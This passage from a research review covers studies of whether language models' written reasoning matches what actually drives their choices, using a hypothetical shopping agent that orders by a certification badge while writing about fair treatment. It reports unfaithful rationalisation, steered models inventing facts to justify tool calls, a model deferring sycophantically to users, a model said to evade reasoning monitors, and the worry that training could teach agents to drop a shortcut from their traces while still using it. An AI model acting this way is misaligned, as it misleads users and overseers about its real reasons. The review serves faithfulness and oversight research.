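Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, which, unlike those five models, was trained to reason at length. The early probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had little more effect than steering in random directions. The researchers suggest that in such models the answer depends more on what the trace contains.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the decision whether to call a tool, such as a search function. Probes predicted this decision before the reasoning trace began, with an AUC above 0.9 on two benchmarks. Some of these predictions may be easy, because a prompt can come with no tools, in which case the probe need only detect their absence.

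The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Steering of similar strength along an unrelated direction, which separates true statements from false ones, changed none, so the effect seems specific to tool use.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it again noted that the user wanted music and not a change of volume, but then set the volume to 100 as if that would play the song. On one benchmark, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of these, and in 53 they found that the model had invented a fact, a default setting or a wish of the user's.

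That resembles the way some justifications in ordinary text alter the facts to fit a decision. But the researchers had caused this decision, so the experiment shows how a model may explain an inclination it already has and does not measure how often this happens when nobody interferes.

### Hints that leave no mark on the trace

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for rationalisation without steering the models. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already written as if by the model, or a tag in the question's metadata. They repeated each question so that the hint pointed to each option once.

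They called a response "motivated" if the hint had made the model switch to the hinted answer, "aligned" if the model would have given that answer anyway, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer despite the hint. When the hint came from an expert or appeared in metadata, they discarded traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". The remaining task was to distinguish motivated from aligned responses, which end in the same answer and may read alike.

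Probes applied at the end of the trace made this distinction better than GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the whole trace. The margin was clear for Qwen and Gemma and narrower for Llama. Probes applied before the trace began did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. In a harder version of the task, they also had to separate motivated from resistant responses before the trace began, and their AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82. Probes with that accuracy would help in choosing which decisions to check, but they would miss many cases and raise many false alarms.

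The comparison gives the probes an advantage because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same model, benchmark and type of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. A stronger reader, or one trained on the same examples, might do better.

The labels also correlate with whether the model's answer is correct. In an aligned response, the hint named the answer the model already preferred, which for a competent model is usually the right one. Most hints that make a model switch point to a wrong answer. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting correct answers rather than the hint's influence. Comparing only cases with wrong hints would help settle this. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features the probes rely on, and that models may process correct and misleading hints differently.

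Another of their results shows the weakness of decoding. At the end of the trace, a probe could recover which option the hint had named more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% to 25% by chance. Accuracy was also high when the model had ignored the hint. In one setting, with Qwen and an expert's hint, it started at 99%, fell almost to chance in the middle of the trace and rose to 95% at the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares its answer, but it might equally do so to reject the hint.

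### Concepts that are present but don't decide

Researchers use a probe to detect one thing they have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers can describe each feature in words by looking at the texts that activate it. In one model, a feature responded to Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet.

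Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used this tool on five models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered questions directly and again after writing out its reasoning, and the researchers kept the questions where both answers agreed. They identified the features active at the answer in both runs, subtracted those shared features from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

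Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

If a model gives answer B a probability of 0.9 and removing the features lowers this to 0.3, Δp is 0.6.

The similarity of features between the two runs was a poor predictor of whether those features affected the answer. Cases with above-median similarity had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when the researchers changed the activations by the same amount. The intervention therefore identifies features that the answer depends on, which a description of the active features can't do.

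Removing the strongest features, whether shared or not, had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so the two groups may overlap a good deal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a single figure for a model could be misleading.

A high Δp, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence of faithfulness, wouldn't reveal a surrogate criterion. An agent that decides by the badge could represent the badge both when it answers directly and when it reasons first. Removing that feature would then lower the probability of ordering from Supplier A, and Δp would be high even though the trace was only about fair treatment. The researchers' examples include important shared features that are absent from the written reasoning.

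An agent's activations can also contain information about which option is better when the agent chooses a worse one. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on a simulated shopping site. For each product an agent could click on, the researchers let the agent continue 40 times and averaged its final reward, a score for how well the purchase matched the request. They trained probes to predict which of two products led to the higher reward. At 40% to 44% of the decisions examined, the probe identified the better product and the agent picked the worse one. The reverse happened at only 8% to 13%.

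This doesn't show that the agents had worked out which product was better. The researchers trained the probes on the correct rankings, so a probe may combine information that the agent never combines. Simple word matching between the request and the product also predicted the better choice fairly well.

Steering gave clearer but mixed results. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had small, inconsistent effects on the agents' choices. Pushing them along a different direction, fitted to how activations change with expected reward, worked more reliably and raised Qwen2.5-32B's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452. So a direction that is good for reading information from activations can be poor for changing behaviour.

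### Separating fair treatment from the badge

Simply finding a "fairness" feature in the shopping agent would prove very little. The retailer's instructions contain the word "fairly", and the badge reads "Fair Work Certified", so the feature would probably be active however the agent chose. A useful experiment would need separate representations of the badge and of what the labour record shows:

1. The tester writes many supplier tasks in which the badge and the quality of the labour record vary independently. The agent opens the record before choosing, so both are available to it.
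2. The tester trains one probe for the badge and another for a good record, then checks each on new suppliers while holding the other feature fixed.
3. The tester steers along each direction separately, just before the agent chooses, and measures the change in the probability that it orders from A. Random directions of the same length serve as a comparison.
4. Under the same steering, the tester asks the agent whether A has a badge and what its latest audit found.
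5. The tester compares the justifications that the agent writes in each condition.

The badge direction v_b and the record direction v_r may overlap, in which case steering along one also changes the other. The tester can remove the overlap from the badge direction with

v_b′ = v_b − [(v_b · v_r) / (v_r · v_r)] v_r

and do the same for the record direction. Steering along v_b′ then leaves the component along v_r unchanged at that layer, though later layers could mix the two again.

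If the agent relies on a surrogate criterion, its orders would change when the tester steers along the badge direction but hardly change along the record direction, while its justifications would still name fair treatment. Steering along the record direction would change both the order and the claim about fair treatment in an agent that uses the record as the retailer intended.

The questions in step 4 are needed because steering can leave the agent's order unchanged for different reasons. If steering changes the agent's account of the audit but not its order, the agent has probably taken in the record without using it. If neither changes, the steering itself may have failed, as steering along the probe's direction often did on the shopping site.

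A behavioural swap test is easier to run and can be enough to show that the order depends on the badge. The internal experiment could add evidence about what the agent had registered when it wrote its justification, but not about whether it meant to mislead the retailer.

Research on two-step questions suggests another sign to look for. When asked where a film's director was born, a model can first identify the director or go straight from the film to a place it associates with the film. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that activations contain the intermediate fact when a model takes both steps, but not when it uses a shortcut. Similarly, the activations of an agent that goes straight from the badge to "treats its workers fairly" might not represent the audit.

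No published study seems to have carried out the whole experiment on an agent, but several cover parts of it. *BACH-V* (2026) trained separate probes for different human values in Qwen3-8B and found that strengthening a value's representation changed the model's judgements and decisions. The study did not include a competing proxy. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering switched which tool a model called in 56% to 78% of the tool pairs tested, across eight models. Steering can therefore change an agent's actions, at least when the agent is choosing between named tools.

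*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests something closer to a misleading cue. As a GPT-OSS-20B agent moved through a grid of squares, objects that resembled the goal but were irrelevant to the task biased where it went. Probes could decode the real goal's location, yet replacing activations didn't reliably change the agent's behaviour. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise found a limited link between what models represent and what they do. Steering a model's beliefs about its opponent moved its strategy in the expected direction in about 70% of trials of repeated games, but did no better than chance in a word game.

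### Limits of the current evidence

All of these experiments need access to a model's activations, so outsiders can run them only on models with published weights. Most of the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Users of closed models have to rely on the models' text, which may be getting less informative. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model could evade monitoring of its reasoning under adversarial conditions. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the overview describes a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6.

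The tasks were also short. Most had two to five possible answers and one obvious place to put a probe, just before the reasoning. A shopping agent may open a dozen pages and write a little reasoning before each click. By the time it places the order, its earlier clicks may have excluded the better supplier, in which case a probe at the last step would miss that choice.

Probes can also respond to something that is only correlated with the feature they are named after. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), which steers models along directions linked to their assumptions about users, warns that such directions may capture correlated features of the language. In the supplier experiment, good labour records might be shorter or more cheerfully worded than bad ones, and a probe could learn to detect those differences. To check for the effect of wording, the tester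 would need some good records in blunt language and some bad ones in reassuring language.

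## Can training or task design make justifications match the criterion?

Training can make language models much better at reporting what their choices depend on, at least where researchers can measure the right answer. But more accurate reports don't make an agent act on the value its user gave it. A model can learn to report that a cue decided its answer and still follow the cue. Changes to the task, such as hiding a badge, affect the choice directly, but researchers have tested few of them on agents with a stated value.

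### An honest agent can still choose by the badge

In the invented test with four versions of one order, the agent mostly followed the badge but wrote about fair treatment. The justification and the criterion could come to match in two ways, again with invented figures:

| | Effect of the badge | Effect of the record | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 55 points | 10 points | "Supplier A treats its workers fairly" |
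| After learning to report its criterion | 55 points | 10 points | "Supplier A is certified, and I gave its labour record little weight" |
| After learning to use the value | 5 points | 60 points | "Supplier A treats its workers fairly" |

An agent that learns only to report its actual criterion still sends as many orders to bad employers as before, but the retailer can now see the problem and tell the agent to read the audits. An agent that learns to use the labour record may write the same justification as before, although it is now true. The retailer couldn't tell from the justification that anything had improved and would need another swap test.

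### Teaching models to report their weights

To train a model to report its criteria accurately, researchers need to know what those criteria are. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences of their own design:

1. They created 100 characters who each faced one kind of decision. "Macbeth" chose between condos, for example, and "Thor" between refrigerators. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height.
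2. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character. If ω_i is the weight of attribute i and x_i an option's normalised value on it, the character always took the option with the higher Σ ω_i x_i. The weights themselves never appeared in the training examples.
3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and fitted a regression to find the weights the models had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
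4. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute.
5. They trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

Finally, they used 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had no training on these characters' preferences, so their choices reflected their existing associations with each character. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights fitted to their choices.

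| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Squaring the correlations shows that GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 21% of the variation in its own weights before the training and 50% afterwards. Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation observed in people at about 0.80, which is equivalent to about 64% of the variation.

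The models may have introspected, or they may have just guessed better. General knowledge is a poor explanation for their reports of the instilled preferences. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, the models couldn't see their earlier choices when they reported, and the original models did no better than chance, or barely better. But training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it to describe him as someone who likes them, without the model inspecting how it chooses. The researchers acknowledge this and say they didn't test for introspection.

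Guessing is harder to rule out for the models' own preferences. GPT-4o presumably picks Valjean's cereal from what it knows about the character and about cereals, and it could estimate the weights from the same knowledge. The training might then have improved its reports only by teaching it to use the scale, for instance when to give a negative weight. Training a second model on the same reports and asking it to estimate GPT-4o's weights would help show whether GPT-4o is guessing.

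The difference would matter to the retailer if the agent had an odd criterion, such as a leaf badge or a place in the top row, because a guess based on common sense is good only when the agent decides as a sensible buyer would. The retailer would also have to know to ask about the badge or the position, since the models in this experiment reported on a given set of attributes.

### Can another model explain it as well?

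Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, choosing wording that changed about half of Qwen3-8B's answers. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and, separately, Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the original Qwen3-8B's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

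The Qwen copy got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Qwen without this training scored 8.9%, but that comparison overstates the training's effect. The gap was smaller when predicting only whether the answer would change, where the Qwen copy scored 87.0, Llama 70.5 and untrained Qwen 44.4. The untrained model predicted only 8.6% of the time that the hint would change the answer.

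To predict what Qwen would say without the hint, the copy may only have needed to ignore the hint and answer the question itself. It shares Qwen's knowledge and most of its mistakes, whereas Llama has its own. A retailer would find a report like "without the badge I would have ordered from Supplier B" useful however the agent arrived at it, but an agent can produce that report without any insight into how the badge affected its choice.

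The experiment also leaves the original Qwen unchanged and trains a separate copy to explain it. Li and colleagues accept that this isn't strictly self-explanation. If the retailer's agent were trained further to explain itself, that training might also change how it chooses, and its reports could then accurately describe how it chose before the training but not how it chooses now.

They also propose the reverse, training a model to behave as its explanations say, but haven't tested it. In the supplier case, an agent that said "I chose Supplier A because it treats its workers fairly" would be trained to choose suppliers on that basis, which is what the retailer wanted. But almost any order could be justified as "fair treatment", so somebody would have to decide which choice the explanation requires. If the trainer decided by checking certificates, the agent would learn to choose certified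 suppliers, whether or not they treat their workers fairly.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts another answer

Hase and Potts turn counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's other answers, into a training method called Counterfactual Simulation Training. In its main version, each question has two possible answers and a cue, such as a professor's opinion about which is right:

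1. The model answers with the cue, writing out its reasoning, and again without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts what the first model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence openly, and tries up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
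4. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

The researchers score the result by how well the simulator detects the cue's influence. If it catches a share t of the cases where the cue changed the answer, and raises a false alarm in a share f of the others, the score is

√(t × (1 − f))

A model that always claimed to have followed the cue would score zero, because f would be 1. On a set of logic problems, training raised t from 12% to 87% for GPT-OSS-120B while f stayed below 3%. But when Mehta instructed models to look for and report hints, they often appeared to report hints that weren't there.

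The improvement carried over to cues that the training hadn't included. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, also improved by 28 to 47 points on three sets of questions it hadn't trained on. Describing the test to Qwen3-235B in the prompt helped, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points. Giving GPT-OSS-120B more reasoning effort made little difference.

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman ate the doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning. GPT-OSS-120B normally judged this unacceptable, but it changed its answer when the user suggested otherwise. Before training, its reasoning didn't mention the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate, but wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the user's answer. Hase and Potts intend this result, since their method takes no position on which evidence a model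 should rely on. The trained model may therefore defer to users and professors as much as before.

The method worked much less well for cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score on these rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option. The researchers suspect that language models' handling of negation causes the difficulty. For more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different mineral, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. Training on cues didn't help with these general changes, nor did training on general changes help with cues.

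This matters for a shopping agent because much of what it sees doesn't favour one named answer. A low rating counts against a product, and a missing badge may count against a supplier even though the page has no text about it that the agent could cite.

### Passing the test without becoming more open

Training rewards the reasoning for passing a check, so a model might learn only how to pass it. For example, it might learn a stock admission that it was influenced and use it whenever a cue looks persuasive. The low rate of false alarms counts against this, since the trained model mostly made the admission only when the cue had changed its answer. But its failure with cues against an option suggests that it learned something narrower than reporting whatever influenced it.

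On two of the four datasets with general changes, the simulator became more accurate because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. This is a clearer warning that the measure can rise for reasons other than better explanations, even when nobody is deceived. Hase and Potts could detect this because they also ran a simulator that was given only the answers.

Training that rewards predictability could also favour a surrogate criterion. An agent that always buys from the badge holder is almost perfectly predictable, while one that weighs overtime against wages and complaints is harder to predict. If nobody checks the orders against the labour records, the agent could raise its score by relying more on the badge.

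Plunkett and colleagues also mention the concern that training advanced models directly on their reasoning traces could encourage deception. Suppose a grader marks down every trace in which the agent says it followed a badge. The agent can earn a better mark by reading the audits, but it takes less work to follow the badge and leave that out of the trace. Plunkett and colleagues hope that training on accurate self-reports can improve the traces without this danger. That seems more likely when the correct report comes from measured choices, as in their experiment, than when a grader judges how candid the text sounds.

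Li and colleagues add that better self-reports may lead people to rely on them too much, and advise testing the reports against experiments on the model whenever the stakes are high.

### Reasons written backwards from a known answer

Some training data consists of justifications written for answers that are already known. Developers often have good answers to questions but no reasoning to go with them, so they show a model the question and the answer, ask it to write the steps between, and train other models on the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures in three ways how much the known answer shapes those steps.

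The simplest is word overlap, the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the trace, leaving out words already in the question. Another measure concerns the writing itself. Let H be the model's uncertainty about the next token, Q the question, A the answer, and R_t the trace up to token t. The measure is the average over all tokens of

H(next token | Q, R_t) − H(next token | Q, A, R_t)

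If the model gives two words equal probability without the answer, and gives one of them all the probability with the answer, that token contributes one bit. A high average means the model relied on the answer throughout. The remaining measure is how much the finished trace helps predict the answer. This measure is ambiguous because sound reasoning should also point towards its conclusion.

Peng and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write traces under several instructions. The scores below all use the same scale, and a lower score means less dependence on the answer.

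| Instruction to the model | Word overlap | Dependence while writing | Answer predictable from trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect question and answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| A stronger version of the same | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made its traces look slightly less dependent on the answer, with word overlap falling by 3 to 4 per cent, but the model's dependence on the answer while writing rose by about 11 per cent. These changes are modest, but someone who checked only the wording would have wrongly concluded that the instruction made the model less dependent on the answer. The researchers compare the result with people who have to keep a white bear in mind in order to avoid thinking of it, though their experiment doesn't show that anything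 similar happens inside the model.

The plan worked better on all three measures. The model first writes a sequence of labelled steps, such as planning, inference and evaluation, and describes what each step should do without giving its result ("calculate the ratio" rather than the ratio itself). It then writes the full trace from the plan, while it still has access to the answer.

Qwen3-8B also did better after training on the planned traces, scoring 56.3 on a test of open-ended questions, compared with 50.8 after the ordinary backward traces and 52.8 after those with the stronger instruction to hide the answer. On competition mathematics, training on any version lowered the score, from 70.0 for the untrained model to 33.3 with ordinary backward traces and 40.0 with planned ones. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the lack of comparable mathematics in the training data.

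A trace that depends less on the answer can still be unfaithful. Qwen3-4B wrote the traces, but a different model, Qwen3-Max, had produced the answers, so the traces could not describe how those answers were reached. The plan makes a trace read more like an independent derivation. If an agent had already ordered from Supplier A because of the badge, the same technique might give the retailer a more convincing but still inaccurate account of the decision.

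### Committing to criteria in advance

The retailer could try to change the criterion the agent uses to decide, rather than improve the agent's report. For example, it could have the agent state what would count as evidence for the value before the agent sees any options.

Task design can work very well in people. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to match male and female applicants with jobs that fit gender stereotypes. Participants changed their idea of what the job required to suit the credentials of whichever applicant had the preferred gender, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicants' gender.

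The effect may not always be that strong. *Creative destruction in science* warns that many published findings, perhaps most, don't readily replicate, and lists gender discrimination in hiring among the topics researchers have recently re-examined.

Committing to a standard in advance seems best suited to preventing shifting standards, where a model weighs the same debt differently for two applicants. It is less clear that it prevents surrogate criteria. The agent could write, before opening any listings, that a fair employer is one with a recognised certificate, and then apply that standard consistently. The retailer would at least see the standard before the agent placed an order, and could object.

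Stating a criterion also doesn't bind an agent that is free to ignore it. The agents that planned to look for family-owned cafés had named a sensible criterion, but they then filtered by star rating. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants committed to their criteria before they knew the applicants' gender, whereas the agents looked for cafés on a page that already showed star ratings.

Few studies have tested this measure directly on language models. Betley and colleagues studied a similar case, in which models made random choices. GPT-5.5 followed its own preferences much less when it used a simulated coin than when it used a clock, which let it pick a rule after seeing the time. Unlike the coin, which limits what the model can do later, a written commitment depends on the model following it.

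Supplying the criteria doesn't remove the influence of surface features either. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models score ten-question job interviews using a five-point rubric, 20 times per condition. Candidates who phrased their answers cautiously were more likely to receive "do not advance" or "advance with reservations" than those who phrased them confidently. Every prompt included the rubric, so the experiment can't show whether scores would have been worse without it. The researchers also wrote the rubric, and a model might treat its own criteria differently.

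A better test would use the supplier orders again and vary the badge and the labour record independently. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, the agent would write its criteria before the listings load. If commitment works, the agent's choices in those runs should depend less on the badge and more on the labour record. A justification that quotes the criteria wouldn't show that commitment works, because an agent can quote them and still choose suppliers by the badge.

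### Hiding the badge

One way to stop an agent from choosing by a discount badge is to hide the badge. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest this, as well as highlighting options that fit the user's value, but they tested neither. The two coding agents that graded answers by their labels provide some evidence that hiding a cue works. Hiding the labels removed the bias in both agents, while asking them to decide what to load removed it in only one. It therefore seems safer for the software to remove the cue than to leave the decision to the agent.

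Other features can carry the same information. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines how small details in anonymised résumés may still suggest where an applicant comes from. The study added a marker, such as the language Tamil, to a résumé and had 18 models compare the versions with and without it, in both orders. It reports demographic bias through such markers. An employer might value an extra language for its own sake, so comparing two languages would be a cleaner test than comparing one language with none.

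Without the badge, the supplier agent might turn to the labour records, or it might choose whichever listing comes first. The coding agents had only the answers left to judge, but a supplier page still has photographs, star ratings and an order of listings. The tester should therefore check that the labour records influence the agent's choice more when the badge is removed.

Hiding the badge also has a drawback, since a retailer with four hundred suppliers may have good reason to use certification as a first filter. One compromise is to let the agent filter by badge, then remove the badges before it compares the remaining suppliers' records. That would prevent a certificate from outweighing a bad audit in the final choice, though the agent would still exclude uncertified suppliers early.

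Gebreegziabher and colleagues also warn that anyone who can mask a badge to make an agent search carefully can also emphasise one to manipulate it. A marketplace that earns money from sponsored listings would have little reason to hide them, so it is more natural to put the mask in the agent's own software.

### Evidence on both sides, and more searching

The task could also require the agent to give evidence for and against each supplier before it orders. For Supplier A, an honest attempt would turn up the unpaid overtime, and the retailer would see it next to the certificate. But the agent could easily satisfy the requirement without that effort by writing that A is certified but that delivery may take a week. A grader who checks only for an objection would accept this, much as the graders of medical answers accepted text that was on topic but didn't meet the criterion.

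A stricter version would require the agent to raise an objection based on the labour record. The tester could plant a serious problem in some of the records, then see whether the agent finds it and whether it still places the order. No one appears to have tested this on shopping agents with a stated value.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues suspect that common training methods reward agents for finishing in few steps. They propose rewarding exploration and penalising premature commitment instead, but this is also untested. An agent rewarded for each page it opens may open the audit and learn nothing from it. In the researchers' own data, longer runs are only weakly linked to better choices, so the number of steps would be a poor basis for reward.

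*CAVEAT* gave agents a tool to check whether their search was complete, which improved their purchases, but the tool checked for something definite. An agent can tell when to stop looking for "the lightest laptop under $1,000" but not for "an employer that treats its workers fairly."

### Asking the user what the value means

Some of the vagueness comes from the retailer, so the agent could ask whether fair treatment means pay above the legal minimum, no unpaid overtime, or few complaints, and whether a strong record on one may make up for a weak record on another. The answers would turn part of the value into preferences, which leave less room to substitute a proxy. They would also help a tester, who could check whether an agent that promised to reject any supplier with unpaid overtime did so.

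Gebreegziabher and colleagues propose that agents help users put their values into words, infer their priorities from earlier conversations, or learn by watching them do a task. They also suggest showing users each step and letting them interrupt when a value is at stake. They cite earlier work in which users could pause an agent before an unwanted action, but they tested none of these ideas with their own agents.

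An agent that learns from past behaviour can learn the wrong criterion. If the retailer used to buy from certified suppliers because reading audits took too long, its order history contains the shortcut that it now wants the agent to avoid. Models in the *Deep Value Benchmark* mostly picked up that kind of superficial pattern instead of the value behind it. The agent could distinguish the two by asking the retailer about a case where the certification and the labour record disagree: "Supplier A is certified but has unpaid overtime, and Supplier B is uncertified with a clean audit. Which would you choose?" The agent would have to read the labour records before it could ask this.
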